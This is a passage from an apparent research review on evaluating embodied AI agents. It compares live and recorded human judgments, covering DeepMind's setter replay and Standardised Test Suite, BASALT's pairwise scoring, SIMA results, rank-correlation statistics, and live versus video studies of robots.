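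These changes bring the tests closer to a session with a person, who would be annoyed by an agent that picked up the right tool and then threw it away. But they test whether the agent stops when a task is done, and testing whether it stops when told to requires a partner. The sequences are also fixed, so if the agent goes wrong at step two, the program only withholds step three.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), SIMA 1 was scored on the new and much harder set of tasks, so the two agents faced the same standard.

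The comparison with people is less straightforward. The SIMA Team reports human performance both with and without the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds, but SiliconANGLE quotes only one figure for people. People lost time to inattention, equipment delays and fiddly controls. In the sequences, people saw all the steps at the start, while the agent got them one at a time.

The human comparison also depends on who plays. The players in the main comparison had experience with the games. For ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, neither of which SIMA 2 had trained on, the team recruited people new to the games and counted only their first attempts, because newcomers learned the rules within two or three tasks. On a subset of the tasks, these people succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft.

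The team also warns against reading too much into similar success rates, because people more often ran out of time, while agents tended to fail by exploring badly. More time would help the people, but might do little for an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place.

### What a label can tell that a choice cannot

Pairwise comparisons show which agent judges prefer, but not whether either agent succeeds at the task. Suppose two agents never find a cave, but judges always prefer the one that walks sensibly towards the hills over the one that stands still. The results would be identical for two agents that always find a cave, if judges always preferred the one that took a shorter route. Success labels would separate the two pairs, scoring both agents in the first at 0% and both in the second at 100%, but would show a tie within each pair.

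In BASALT, one judge of the waterfall task compared two players that both seem to have failed. The judge complained that the left player could not even climb the mountain, and preferred the right player, who "didn't finish the tasks" but could at least get around. TrueSkill counts this as a win, just as it would if the right player had finished.

TrueSkill's predictions depend only on differences in skill, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so adding 100 points to every agent's skill would change none of them. The comparisons therefore don't set a skill level at which an agent counts as able to do the task. BASALT's normalised scores also depend on who else is in the pool. If the organisers had left out the two human experts, the pool's average would have been lower and GoUp's score higher, for the same videos.

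The experts and the random agent give readers fixed points to compare against. GoUp's average lies a little over halfway from the random agent's to the experts', but that doesn't mean it did half as much as the experts or succeeded half as often.

Pairwise choices capture quality and partial progress better than labels do. Milani and colleagues argue that it is hard to score an agent on its own when it completes only part of a task, and harder to keep such scores consistent across agents. Choosing the better of two half-built houses is easier. Labels can also miss differences in quality between completed tasks. GoUp created waterfalls at close to the experts' rate, but it scored 1.21 on overall preference, against their 1.94 and 2.42.

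A success rate can be interpreted on its own, but only for a particular set of tasks. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary of the original SIMA work, reports that SIMA 1 succeeded at 34% of its tasks in the game No Man's Sky, compared with 60% for human players. That 34% cannot be compared with SIMA 2's 65% because the tasks were different, so Google DeepMind had to run SIMA 1 again on the new tasks.

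The SIMA Team also collected human preferences between pairs of recordings. It used them to adjust the instructions for a Gemini model that scores videos from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. These preferences can show whether the model ranks videos correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold, because adding 20 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. To check the threshold, somebody has to label individual videos.

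Researchers can collect both comparisons between recordings and labels for whether each player succeeded. The team that came second in BASALT 2022 later published *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which reports a success rate for finding caves over 20 seeds alongside the contest's TrueSkill scores. The BASALT form had also included both kinds of question. A judge who has just watched two videos needs only a few more seconds to mark whether each player made a waterfall, so there is little reason to collect only the comparison.

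## Can a new agent be placed inside a recorded human interaction?

BASALT's agents had no partner to talk to. Giving each one a live partner would bring back the problems of live evaluation, including setters who make easier requests of weaker agents. As a compromise, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team took recordings of two people interacting in its simulated house and replaced the solver with a new agent.

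The setter in such a test is a real person whose recorded request was meant for the original solver. The test works as long as the new agent does roughly what that solver did. The team has used two versions, setter replay in 2020 and the Standardised Test Suite (STS) in 2022, which differ mainly in how long the agent has to follow the recording and in what the setter does afterwards.

### Replaying the setter

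Setter replay began as a training aid. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* trained agents in pairs, with a setter that gave instructions and a solver that carried them out. Early in training, many of the setter's instructions were wrong or impossible, so the solver learned nothing from them. The researchers therefore replaced the setter agent with a recorded person in half of the solver's training episodes. The software restored the room to its state at the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's side step by step.

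The team then tested agents the same way, using recordings kept out of training. Raters marked about 10,000 episodes per agent as successes or failures. Each recording also contained a person's solution, so the team could check automatically whether the agent had first lifted the same object as the person. This check was only a rough guide, because more than one object can satisfy the same request.

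A replayed setter follows the original solver's timing, so the team had to leave out two prompts. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a later wording of both prompts.

Under the instruction "Do two things in a row", the setter asks for one thing and, when the solver has finished, asks for another. Suppose the original solver took 20 seconds to lift a duck, and the setter then typed "now put it on the bed". A new agent that needs 30 seconds gets the second request while it is still looking for the duck, while one that needs only 10 seconds has to wait for the request.

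A "Hand me" request requires the setter to take the object and hold it. On replay, the setter's avatar grabs at the same time and place as in the recording, so if the agent arrives five seconds late or from the other side, the object isn't there to take. "Bring me" requests could stay in the test because the solver can complete them without the setter's help.

The replayed setter can also get in the agent's way, because its avatar walks the recorded route whatever the agent is doing. It may also disturb an object the agent needs. The team says this happened in very few episodes and could only lower an agent's score. A live setter can step aside, and the team suggests this may be one reason its best agent did about two points better with live partners.

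The agent can also make the setter's recorded instruction wrong. It can act from the first step, while the setter is still walking round the room deciding what to ask, which took people 26 seconds on average. If the agent carries the duck off the bed in that time, "lift the duck on the bed" no longer makes sense. A live setter would notice and ask for something else.

### How the Standardised Test Suite works

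The STS avoids this problem by giving the agent no control until a chosen point in the recording. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recorded interactions. Each scenario has a stretch of history, a takeover point and a time limit. The first suite had ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting and arranging objects.
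2. The software replays the history. The agent receives what the original solver saw and read, and its avatar does exactly what the original solver did.
3. At the takeover point, the agent begins to choose its own actions. The setter's avatar stops moving and typing.
4. The agent acts for a fixed time, and the software records this continuation.
5. The agent attempts every scenario ten times, which makes 1,600 continuations.
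6. Raters watch the videos and mark the first moment of success or failure in each.
7. The agent's score is the percentage of continuations that succeed, and researchers rank agents by this score.

In one scenario, the instruction is "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". During the replay, the agent sees what the original solver saw, including the moment when the instruction appears. Because the agent has a memory, it may then have some idea where the pillow is, as a person who had just walked through the room would.

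The agent then takes over. In a successful continuation, it picks up the pillow in front of the table and touches the correct candle with it. In one that the rater marks as a failure, it picks up the yellow candle, which the setter had mentioned only as a landmark, and touches a cushion with it. The team points out that the agent had apparently understood "touch" and "yellow candle" without understanding the sentence. Anyone watching the video can see this, but the score doesn't show it.

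The takeover point affects how hard a scenario is. For "take the ball from the shelf", researchers could let the agent take over as soon as the setter has given the instruction, or wait until the original solver has reached the shelf. In the second case, the agent only has to take the ball. Researchers could therefore raise every agent's score on the same instructions by choosing later takeover points.

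The repeats are necessary because agents choose their actions partly at random, and the simulator's physics also varies slightly. The same agent can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. But ten attempts at one scenario tell researchers less than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. Take an extreme case, in which an agent always passes half of the 160 scenarios and always fails the other half. If its 1,600 results were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) would be

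√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600) = 1.25 percentage points.

Since the ten attempts at each scenario always agree, there are only 160 independent results, and the standard error is about 4 points. The team calculated its published error bars across continuations, so they are probably too narrow for predicting how an agent would do on 160 new scenarios.

The rule for raters is also stricter than it was in 2020, when a success at any point in the episode counted. Under the STS rule, an agent that wrongly answers "no" and then changes its answer to "yes" fails. This stops an agent from passing by naming every colour until it names the right one, but an agent also gets no credit for correcting its own mistake.

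People averaged only about 73% on the first suite, though the team says, without showing the data, that experts can score close to 100%. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, usually for making no attempt, being clumsy or running out of time. In the other 41, the rater made a mistake or was very strict, or the answer was ambiguous. For example, some raters rejected a row of objects because the potted plants in it were lying on their sides. If all 41 had counted as successes, the human average would have been about 84%, so an agent that scores 73% has matched a fairly low standard.

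DeepMind's post on *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the STS to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Researchers can reuse the STS scenarios with every agent, just as they reuse ImageNet's photographs with every program. The scoring is different, because ImageNet's labels stay the same for every program, while each agent produces new continuations that somebody has to judge.

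### How the choice of scenarios affects the score

Every agent in the STS faces the same requests, so nobody can give a weak agent easier ones. But the researchers' choice of scenarios affects the result.

In the first suite, each of the 16 categories counted equally. The 2020 evaluation had weighted prompts by how often they appeared in the human recordings, which gave lifting more than three times the weight of arranging. Most of the team's agents were bad at arranging objects, so equal weights probably gave them lower scores.

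The mix of questions and instructions can also change how agents rank. The team tested an agent with no vision, which did reasonably well on questions, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. In an invented example, a blind agent passes 50% of questions and no instructions, while a clumsy agent that can see passes 40% of questions and 30% of instructions. The sighted agent wins by 35% to 25% if the suite is half questions and half instructions, but the blind agent wins by 40% to 38% if four-fifths of the scenarios are questions. The team suggests that a later version of the score could penalise guessing.

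*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes two ways to find scenarios. Researchers can decide which skills to test and then search the recordings for examples. This takes time, and the score may diverge from live results if people rarely ask for those skills. Alternatively, they can take stored interactions between people and agents, sort them by the setter's verdict, and draw some or all of the scenarios from the failures. This is quicker and stays closer to what people ask for.

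The team combined the two approaches for the first suite. It searched a month of recordings of pairs of people that it had not used for training. Most of the categories followed the prompts from its live evaluations. Within each category, it included scenarios it judged to be easy and hard.

Scenarios drawn from one agent's failures are biased against that agent when researchers use them to compare agents. Suppose agents A and B each fail at 20% of requests, but at different ones. A suite made entirely from A's failures will contain only requests that B can handle, so B will score far higher although the two are equally good. Taking failures from several agents would reduce this bias.

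In some recordings, a second person watches the agent and takes control of its avatar when it is failing at a task. The software logs each takeover, and the team uses this convenient record of failures to find candidate scenarios.

### A harder suite

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces a new suite of 162 scenarios drawn at random from the episodes in which setters tried to make the agent struggle.

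Many of these requests describe an object without naming it, such as "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". Others are odd, such as one setter's instruction to eat two fruits from the pantry, and it isn't obvious how an avatar could do that. A researcher choosing scenarios by hand would probably have dropped this one. If no agent can pass it, it lowers every agent's score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

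Seven of the requests ask the agent to hand something over, but the setter's avatar stands still after the takeover point and cannot take anything. Raters presumably had to count it as a success if the agent brought the object and held it out. Two-step requests can work if the setter gives both steps in one message, as in a request to put the grapes and then the lemon on the dining table.

The team used the suite to compare an agent trained only by imitation with one also trained on human feedback, and the second agent did better. The suite may have favoured it somewhat, because the agents in the team's recordings with people had learned by imitation, so setters were probably targeting such agents' weaknesses. But the second agent also did better with live setters, so the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

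The team also compared a solver trained with setter replay to one trained with a model playing the setter. The two scored about the same with live setters and on the original suite, but the solver trained with setter replay scored significantly better on the harder suite. The original suite therefore seems to have been too easy to separate them. However, the live evaluation didn't separate them either, so the difference may matter only for requests that people seldom make unless asked to be difficult.

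A suite can also have a gap in difficulty. The team describes a case in which agents improve from 40% to 60% by mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then stall because the remaining ones are much harder. Agents may keep improving during the stall without scoring higher. The team recommends including plenty of medium scenarios and issuing a new version when scores level off, while still testing agents on the old version so that results stay comparable.

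It also suggests choosing or filtering scenarios so that the suite agrees better with live scores. The first suite already ranked agents in much the same order as live setters did. Researchers who filter the scenarios should check the result on agents that played no part in the filtering, because some scenarios will match the original agents' live scores by luck.

### Putting the world back

For setter replay, the software only has to rebuild the room as it was at the start of the episode. But the STS releases the agent partway through, so every object and both avatars must be exactly where they were in the recording at that moment. Because the physics varies slightly, re-running both people's actions from the start might leave the candle in a different place. The team therefore built software to save and reload the state of the world, and reports that this took significant engineering work,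 especially as the house became more complicated.

Researchers can't reload a physical scene as they can a simulated one. Resetting it by hand, as RoboArena's evaluators did, only roughly restores its starting point. To run an STS scenario on a physical robot, researchers would have to recreate the middle of a task, perhaps with a pillow hanging from the gripper at a certain angle, and have someone stand where the setter stood. The STS team thinks this is probably intractable outside simulation.

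An approximate restoration of the room might still be useful for tasks where a centimetre makes no difference. Restoring the agent's memory would be easier, since researchers could feed the agent the recorded video and commands. But the new robot would need cameras and controls similar to the old robot's, or the recording would not make sense as the new robot's own past.

### Conversations with more than one turn

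The team chose not to keep replaying the setter after the takeover point because the setter's later actions were unlikely to make sense once the agent started to behave differently. A motionless setter avoids this problem, but it cannot hold a conversation.

The team proposes two ways around this. One is to cut a conversation into single-turn scenarios. Suppose a setter typed "put the ball in the box", the solver asked "the white or the red one?", and the setter replied "the red one". In one scenario, the agent takes over after the first message, and raters judge whether it responds sensibly. In another, it takes over after "the red one", and raters judge whether it puts the red ball in the box.

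An agent that never asks questions could pass the second scenario, because a person has already asked the question. The team also says that agents may behave less appropriately once they have departed from the human recording. Suppose an agent passes each of four turns 90% of the time when a person has handled everything before it. Multiplying the four rates gives a 66% chance of passing the whole conversation, but the true figure could be lower, because the agent would have to continue from its own earlier actions.

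*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains that this is a particular danger for agents that learn by imitation, because each mistake can leave the agent in a situation it never saw in training, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total harm grows with the square of the episode's length rather than in proportion to it. Single-turn scenarios hide much of this effect because they keep returning the agent to situations that a person created.

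The team also proposes letting a trained model control the setter after the takeover point. The setter could then identify the requested ball, but when an episode went wrong, researchers would have to work out which of the two models caused the failure.

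## Do live and recorded scores rank agents alike?

In DeepMind's simulated house, live and recorded scores mostly rank agents alike. The Interactive Agents Team published comparisons in 2020 and 2022, and in both, agents that did well with live setters also tended to do well in recordings. This is good evidence that recorded scores can separate poor agents from good ones, but much weaker evidence that they can identify the best of several good agents or predict how often an agent will succeed with a live partner.

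### Same judges, different partners

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* has the simpler design because it varied the setter but not the kind of judge. Either a person played the setter live or the software replayed a recorded one, and in both cases raters judged recordings of the episodes afterwards.

The team tested four agents with live setters, and they ranked in the same order as with replayed ones. The best agent succeeded in 59.01% of episodes with live setters and 57.02% with replayed ones. A random ordering of four agents would match only once in 24 tries, but this order was not hard to reproduce. The four were apparently those that had scored about 20%, 37%, 47% and 57% with replayed setters, and a shift of two points won't reorder agents that are roughly ten points apart.

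The shift itself is probably real. The paper gives 95% margins of ±1.06 and ±0.89 points for the two scores, which combine to

√(1.06² + 0.89²) ≈ 1.4,

so the best agent's advantage with live setters was somewhere between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Live setters could step out of the agent's way, as the team suggests, but they may also have asked for easier things than the recorded setters, who had been talking to people. And if live setters still used the two prompts that the team left out of the replay test, the two scores cover slightly different tasks.

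Agents with a replayed setter had more chance to recover from a bad start, because a replayed episode always ran for two minutes, while a live setter could end the episode once they decided the agent had failed. The true benefit of a live partner could therefore be larger than two points.

### The 2022 correlations

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* covers more agents, but its live and recorded scores differ in more ways, since the partner, the judge and the requests all change. The live scores come from setters who make their own requests and judge how the agent responds. The recorded scores come from the STS, where the setter's avatar stands still and outside raters judge the agent's continuations.

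The paper compares the two sets of scores with Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one ranks the agents by each score and finds the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks. For *n* agents without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Identical orders give a correlation of 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If two neighbours swap places in a list of five, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

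STS scores had a correlation of 0.81 with live scores. The correlations for the two automatic measures were lower, at 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.46 for log probabilities, which measure how well an agent predicts a person's next action. The paper reports that many of the better agents have log probabilities close to the highest achievable, so this measure is mainly useful for identifying poor agents.

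The table converts each correlation into a difference in rank among 19 agents, about the number that the paper's p-values imply. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large differences.

| Measure | Correlation with live scores | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 3.4 places |
| Scripted tests | 0.64 | 4.6 places |
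| Log probabilities | 0.46 | 5.7 places |
| Unrelated order | 0 | 7.7 places |

An agent that ranks fifth on the STS could easily rank second or eighth with live setters. The STS is therefore good enough for discarding the bottom half of the agents, but not for choosing the best one.

### How precise is 0.81?

The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this correlation, which rules out a complete lack of relation but doesn't show how strong the relation is. A rough confidence interval, which is not in the paper, takes three steps:

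1. Convert 0.81 to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical, using the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 1.13.
2. Find the standard error, which for a rank correlation is about √(1.06 / (*n* − 3)). With 19 agents, this is 0.26.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.62 to 1.63, and convert back.

The resulting interval is about 0.55 to 0.93, and the same calculation for the scripted tests gives about 0.25 to 0.85. The two overlap a good deal, and at the low end of its interval the STS would be no better than the scripted tests appeared to be. Overlap is only a rough guide here because the same agents produced both correlations, but 19 agents are too few to be sure that the STS is the better substitute for live testing.

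Even this interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the agents as 19 independent examples. Many of the team's agents were variants of a single design called MIA, differing in the amount of data or the size of the network. The STS might rank similar agents accurately but still be inaccurate for an agent built on different principles.

The 0.81 correlation may also understate the agreement, because live scores vary with the setter and the session. A second live evaluation would not reproduce the first one's order exactly, and the STS is unlikely to match live scores better than they match each other. In RoboColosseum, two halves of the same live evaluation ranked between 59% and about 85% of agent pairs in the same order, depending on the robot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.81 means agreement on roughly 80% of pairs.

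*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows how to allow for this. It compares an AI judge's ratings with those of three people, then compares the people with each other. On audio clarity, the AI judge's average correlation with a person was 0.25. This is less poor than it looks, because the people's average correlation with each other was only 0.47. For the STS, the equivalent would be to run the live evaluation twice and report how well the two rankings agreed.

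More agents would also narrow the interval around 0.81, to about 0.68 to 0.89 with 50 agents. The team had run more than 500 agents through the STS by the time it published, but too few of them had live scores.

### Weak agents are easy to rank

Researchers often weaken an agent on purpose to find out what a missing part contributes. DeepMind's team had one agent without vision and another trained on a sixteenth of the usual data. The paper includes such agents among its baselines, and some of them probably contributed to the 0.81 figure.

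They can raise a correlation a great deal. Suppose five competent agents rank as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Agent | Live rank | Recorded rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Anyone choosing an agent from the recordings would pick D, which came fourth with live setters.

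Adding five crippled agents that take places six to ten, in the same order on both lists, raises the correlation to 0.88, although the recordings remain useless for choosing among A to E. The squared differences still add up to 20, but with ten agents the correlation is 1 − 120/990. Even if the crippled agents' two orders were as unrelated as those of the competent ones, it would be 0.76.

This is an extreme case, and nothing in the paper suggests that the STS was useless for the better agents. The paper describes the STS as sensitive across its whole range, unlike log probabilities. Weak agents should also have raised the correlation for the scripted tests, which still reached only 0.64. Including a few weak agents makes sense, because an evaluation method must at least be able to tell a blind agent from a sighted one. But finding out whether the STS can rank good agents would require recalculating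 the correlation without the weak ones.

The team's best agent was too slow to test live, so nobody knows whether live setters would also have ranked it first. Many of the other agents ran at closer to half the intended speed. That slowness could lower an agent's score with a live setter but not on the STS, where the simulator waits for the agent. Larger agents still tended to score better in both evaluations.

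### Two competent agents

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two fairly good agents. The first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recorded episodes and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. They made about five million marks on 364,690 episodes. The team trained a model to predict these marks and used its predictions as rewards to train the second agent, an improved version of the first.

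The improved agent outscored the imitation agent on both protocols, succeeding 89% of the time with live setters, and it completed tasks faster on both. On the STS, it also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Ranking one pair of agents in the same order would normally be weak evidence that live and recorded scores agree, since it would happen by chance half the time. This pair is more informative because one agent was trained on ratings from observers who watched recordings, and people who took part live judged that agent better. What observers counted as progress must have overlapped a good deal with what live participants wanted.

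The agent trained on scripted rewards did poorly on the STS, which revealed a weakness that the scripted tests had missed. The paper says that this agent struggles when interacting with people, but it bases this on STS results and reports no live score. The agent would probably have scored poorly with live setters too, but without that score, the result only supports the claim that the STS is better than scripted tests and doesn't add to the evidence that it agrees with live evaluation.

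The protocols disagreed about one pair of solvers. The solver trained with setter replay beat the one trained with a model as setter on the harder suite, but not with live people. The difficulty of the requests is a more likely explanation than the STS favoring agents used to a partner who doesn't react, because the first suite has the same unresponsive setter and the two solvers tied there.

The 0.81 figure therefore applies only to the first suite and the agents tested on it. The team mentions that the STS correlates well with live judgment when it introduces the harder suite, but a new set of scenarios needs its own comparison with live scores. A suite that concentrates on requests people seldom make can separate agents better but match live scores less well.

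### The same order at different levels

Halving every agent's recorded score would not change the rank correlation. An agent that succeeds with live setters 90% of the time might score 45% on the STS even if both protocols produced the same ranking.

Human solvers averaged about 73% on the first STS but about 96% with live setters. The scores come from separate studies with different requests, and the STS had tight time limits and some very strict raters. Still, 73% would have been far too low as a forecast of how often a person would satisfy a live partner.

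Whether live and recorded scores rank agents alike matters when researchers claim that an agent has reached or passed human level. In a further experiment, the team trained an agent to build towers through two rounds of human feedback, and it then scored better than people on a specially made STS. This result on a recorded test doesn't show that live partners would prefer the agent's towers, because having to take over halfway through someone else's episode may lower people's scores more than the agent's.

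The 2020 comparison is better evidence about score levels, because the live and replayed scores were close as well as in the same order. But it used the same kind of judge for both and replayed whole requests instead of choosing scenarios by category, so we can't assume that STS scores would match live scores as closely.

Recent work on AI judges and simulated users treats ranking and the level of scores as separate questions. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* warns that a judge can rank about as well as a person while its scores are far from the human average. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) checks whether a simulated user ranks agents in the same order as a reference ranking and combines this with a measure of whether the gaps between agents have the right relative size. The gaps help show whether the top agent won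 narrowly or by a wide margin, but they can't reveal a constant error, since subtracting 20 points from every score leaves them unchanged.

A correct ranking may be enough to choose between two agents, but deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use requires an accurate score.

### Requests that need a reply

Neither comparison provides much evidence about back-and-forth interaction. In 2020, the replay test excluded the prompts "hand me" and "do two things in a row". Raters' clips also ended five seconds after the agent's first message, even when the setter was live. If an agent had asked "which duck?", the rater would usually have missed most of what followed. The live setter could affect the score by moving out of the way, but hardly at all by talking.

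The 2022 live evaluation allowed back-and-forth exchanges, but most of the score probably came from single requests. The team lists 25 prompts for people interacting with agents, and only its versions of these same two clearly require the setter to do anything more after the opening request.

Suppose these make up 8% of requests, as they would if every prompt were equally common. Agent A succeeds at 90% of all requests. Agent B succeeds at 90% of single requests but only 10% of those that need a second turn. Live setters would give them

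- A: 90%
- B: 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 10% = 83.6%

On a suite of only single requests, both would score 90%. So B's almost complete failure at two-turn tasks lowers its live score by about six points and doesn't affect its recorded score. If most agents in a comparison differ by much more than six points, live and recorded scores can easily be highly correlated even though only the live scores reflect this failure.

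To test whether live and recorded scores agree on longer exchanges, researchers would have to score those exchanges separately in the live evaluation. They would also need recordings in which something responds to the agent, because a motionless setter stays silent whatever the agent does.

### What newer work adds

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people judged the same embodied agents both live and from recordings. The closest study, *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), uses AI judges. It compares one that interacts with an agent, creating the situations it needs to see, with two that only read records of passive sessions. The interactive judge matched human labels 70% of the time, compared with 40% and 33% for the other two.

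Much of this difference comes from missing evidence. The offline judges answered "insufficient" about half the time, because the session had not tested the quality being judged, while the interactive judge reached a verdict in 92% of cases. Dividing accuracy by the share of cases with a verdict suggests that, when they gave a verdict, the better offline judge was right about 74% of the time and the interactive judge 76%. This assumes that "insufficient" answers counted as errors, which fits the published totals. The weaker offline judge identified 64% of the passes but only 8% of the failures.

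These figures cover individual verdicts, not the ranking of agents, and an AI judge may differ from a person in how much it needs a live test. Still, they suggest that agreement depends on what the recordings contain. DeepMind chose STS scenarios in which someone had just made a request, so raters nearly always had something to judge.

The evidence that human judges rank embodied agents alike in both protocols therefore comes from one laboratory, two versions of one simulated house, and agents that newer ones have surpassed. The 2020 agents had a vocabulary of about 550 words, while SIMA 2 can use language far more freely. An agent that can ask which cup the speaker meant gives a live setter more reason to reply, and the STS leaves out those replies.

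## Does taking part change a person's verdict?

DeepMind's comparisons can't show whether taking part changes a person's verdict, because none of them changed only the judge's role. To isolate that effect, researchers would need a participant and an observer to judge the same behaviour.

Researchers in human-robot interaction, who study how people respond to robots, have come closer to this. They have compared live trials with video for more than twenty years, mainly hoping that video could replace slow and expensive live sessions.

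Moving a judge from the room to a screen usually changes several things at once. The robot no longer approaches or talks to her, and it is no longer physically close to her. If the video is a recording, the robot also can't respond to anything she does.

### The same approach, live and on video

Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, had a wheeled robot bring a television remote control to 15 people, one at a time, in a mock living room. The robot came from the front, the left and the right. Each person also watched videos of the same approaches with an actor in the chair. The videos first showed the whole scene, then switched to the actor's view as the robot drew near. Half the group did the live trial first.

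After each trial, people said which approach they liked most and least and whether the robot's speed was right. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives the agreement expected if each person's live and video answers were unrelated but the totals for each answer stayed the same.

| Question | Same answer live and on video | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most preferred direction | 8 of 14 (57%) | 44% |
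| Least preferred direction | 11 of 13 (85%) | 74% |
| Speed of the robot | 13 of 15 (87%) | 47% |

People's opinions of the robot's speed clearly carried over from one trial to the other. The 85% agreement on the least preferred direction is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach, so even two unrelated sets of answers would have matched most of the time. Agreement on the favourite direction was only a little better than chance. Woods and colleagues plausibly attribute this to people not much minding whether the robot came from the left or the right. Some participants might also have changed their answer after a second live trial.

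The paper reports no significant difference between live and video preferences, using the McNemar–Bowker test. This test takes each pair of answers, such as left and right, and compares the number of people who switched one way with the number who switched the other way:

sum of (switches one way − switches the other way)² / (all switches between the two answers)

Two people switched from left to right and two from right to left. One switched from front to left and one from left to front. The result is

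(2 − 2)² / 4 + (1 − 1)² / 2 = 0,

the lowest possible value, although six of the 14 people had changed their minds. It would still be zero if all 14 had switched, as long as equal numbers went each way. The test can therefore show that video doesn't push the group towards one answer, but it says nothing about whether individuals agree with themselves.

People rated their comfort from 1 to 5, and the team compared live and video ratings using paired t-tests, which divide the average difference between each person's two ratings by its standard error. With 15 people, the result must exceed 2.14 to be significant. For the approach from the right, people rated the live trial slightly more comfortable, but the result was 1.58. The 95% interval runs from a difference about a third as large in the opposite direction to one more than twice as large in the same direction, so the live trial may have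 been no more comfortable than the video, or a good deal more comfortable.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers would first have to decide how large a difference they could ignore, such as half a point on the five-point scale. They would then need enough people for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that margin of zero.

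### The larger study

The same group then ran a larger comparison with 42 people in a rented flat, where the robot brought a snack. People sat at a table, sat in the open, stood in the open or stood against a wall. Each person tried two of these positions, so each comparison involved 21 people. Walters, Lohse and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, summarise the results as high agreement between live and video trials.

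The comfort ratings support this. When people stood against the wall, they rated the frontal approach lowest both live (3.33) and on video (3.62), and they rated the approaches from either side above 4 in both. The differences between live and video were not significant. Finding the same low rating in the same people under both methods is better evidence than a non-significant test alone.

Live and video ratings of the robot's efficiency matched less well for people at the table. They rated an approach from behind and to the right as more efficient live than on video (p = 0.03). This may be luck, since five such tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time if there were no real differences. But the same people also rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind on video, and showed no clear preference live. The video's opening wide shot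 may have drawn their attention to the robot's route, while in the live trial they may have cared only that the snack arrived.

In all these trials, the robot did much the same thing whatever the person did. Walters and colleagues expect video to be less suitable for trials with more interaction, because the robot's physical presence, the timing of its movements and its responses to the person then matter more. None of the trials tested this by varying the amount of interaction. Woods and colleagues had raised the same possibility and gave an example from developmental psychology. Babies interact happily with their mothers over live video, but become very distressed when they see a recording of her, in which her behaviour no longer depends on theirs.

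### Robots on a live video feed

The example of the babies shows why a live feed and a recording are different substitutes for being there. On a live feed, the robot or the mother can still respond, despite not being physically in the room.

One experiment used a live feed to test the effect of a robot's physical presence. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a screen. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request, kept further away from it, and described the interaction more positively.

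Other experiments mostly had similar results. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experimental works, concludes that robots in the room are more persuasive than robots on a screen, and that people see them more positively and perform better with them. The survey looked at the direction of the effects, not their size. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles under one of five conditions, including advice from a robot in the room and advice from the same robot on video. The robot's physical presence helped them learn. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* presents evidence that people may feel more empathy for a physical robot than for simulated versions of it.

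Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a robot on user perceptions*, concluded instead that people would react similarly to a real robot even if it were somewhere else. According to Woods and colleagues, Kidd had also found no significant difference in how people rated a robot head's personality in person and over video. The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. A person can think a robot equally friendly in both settings and still give it more room when it approaches her in person. But the book-moving experiment also found differences on its questionnaire, so the difference between opinions and behaviour doesn't fully explain the conflict.

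These effects matter less for the Playhouse, where a live setter and a rater who watches the episode later both see the agent only on a screen. They could be considerable with a physical robot. An evaluator standing beside an arm that swings quickly towards a bowl may mark it down for alarming her, while a rater watching the video may see only that it picked up the bowl.

Still, none of these experiments tested whether people in the room and people at a screen would agree on whether the robot had done its job. People who keep different distances from a robot could easily agree on whether it delivered the right book.

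### A robot that needs a door opened

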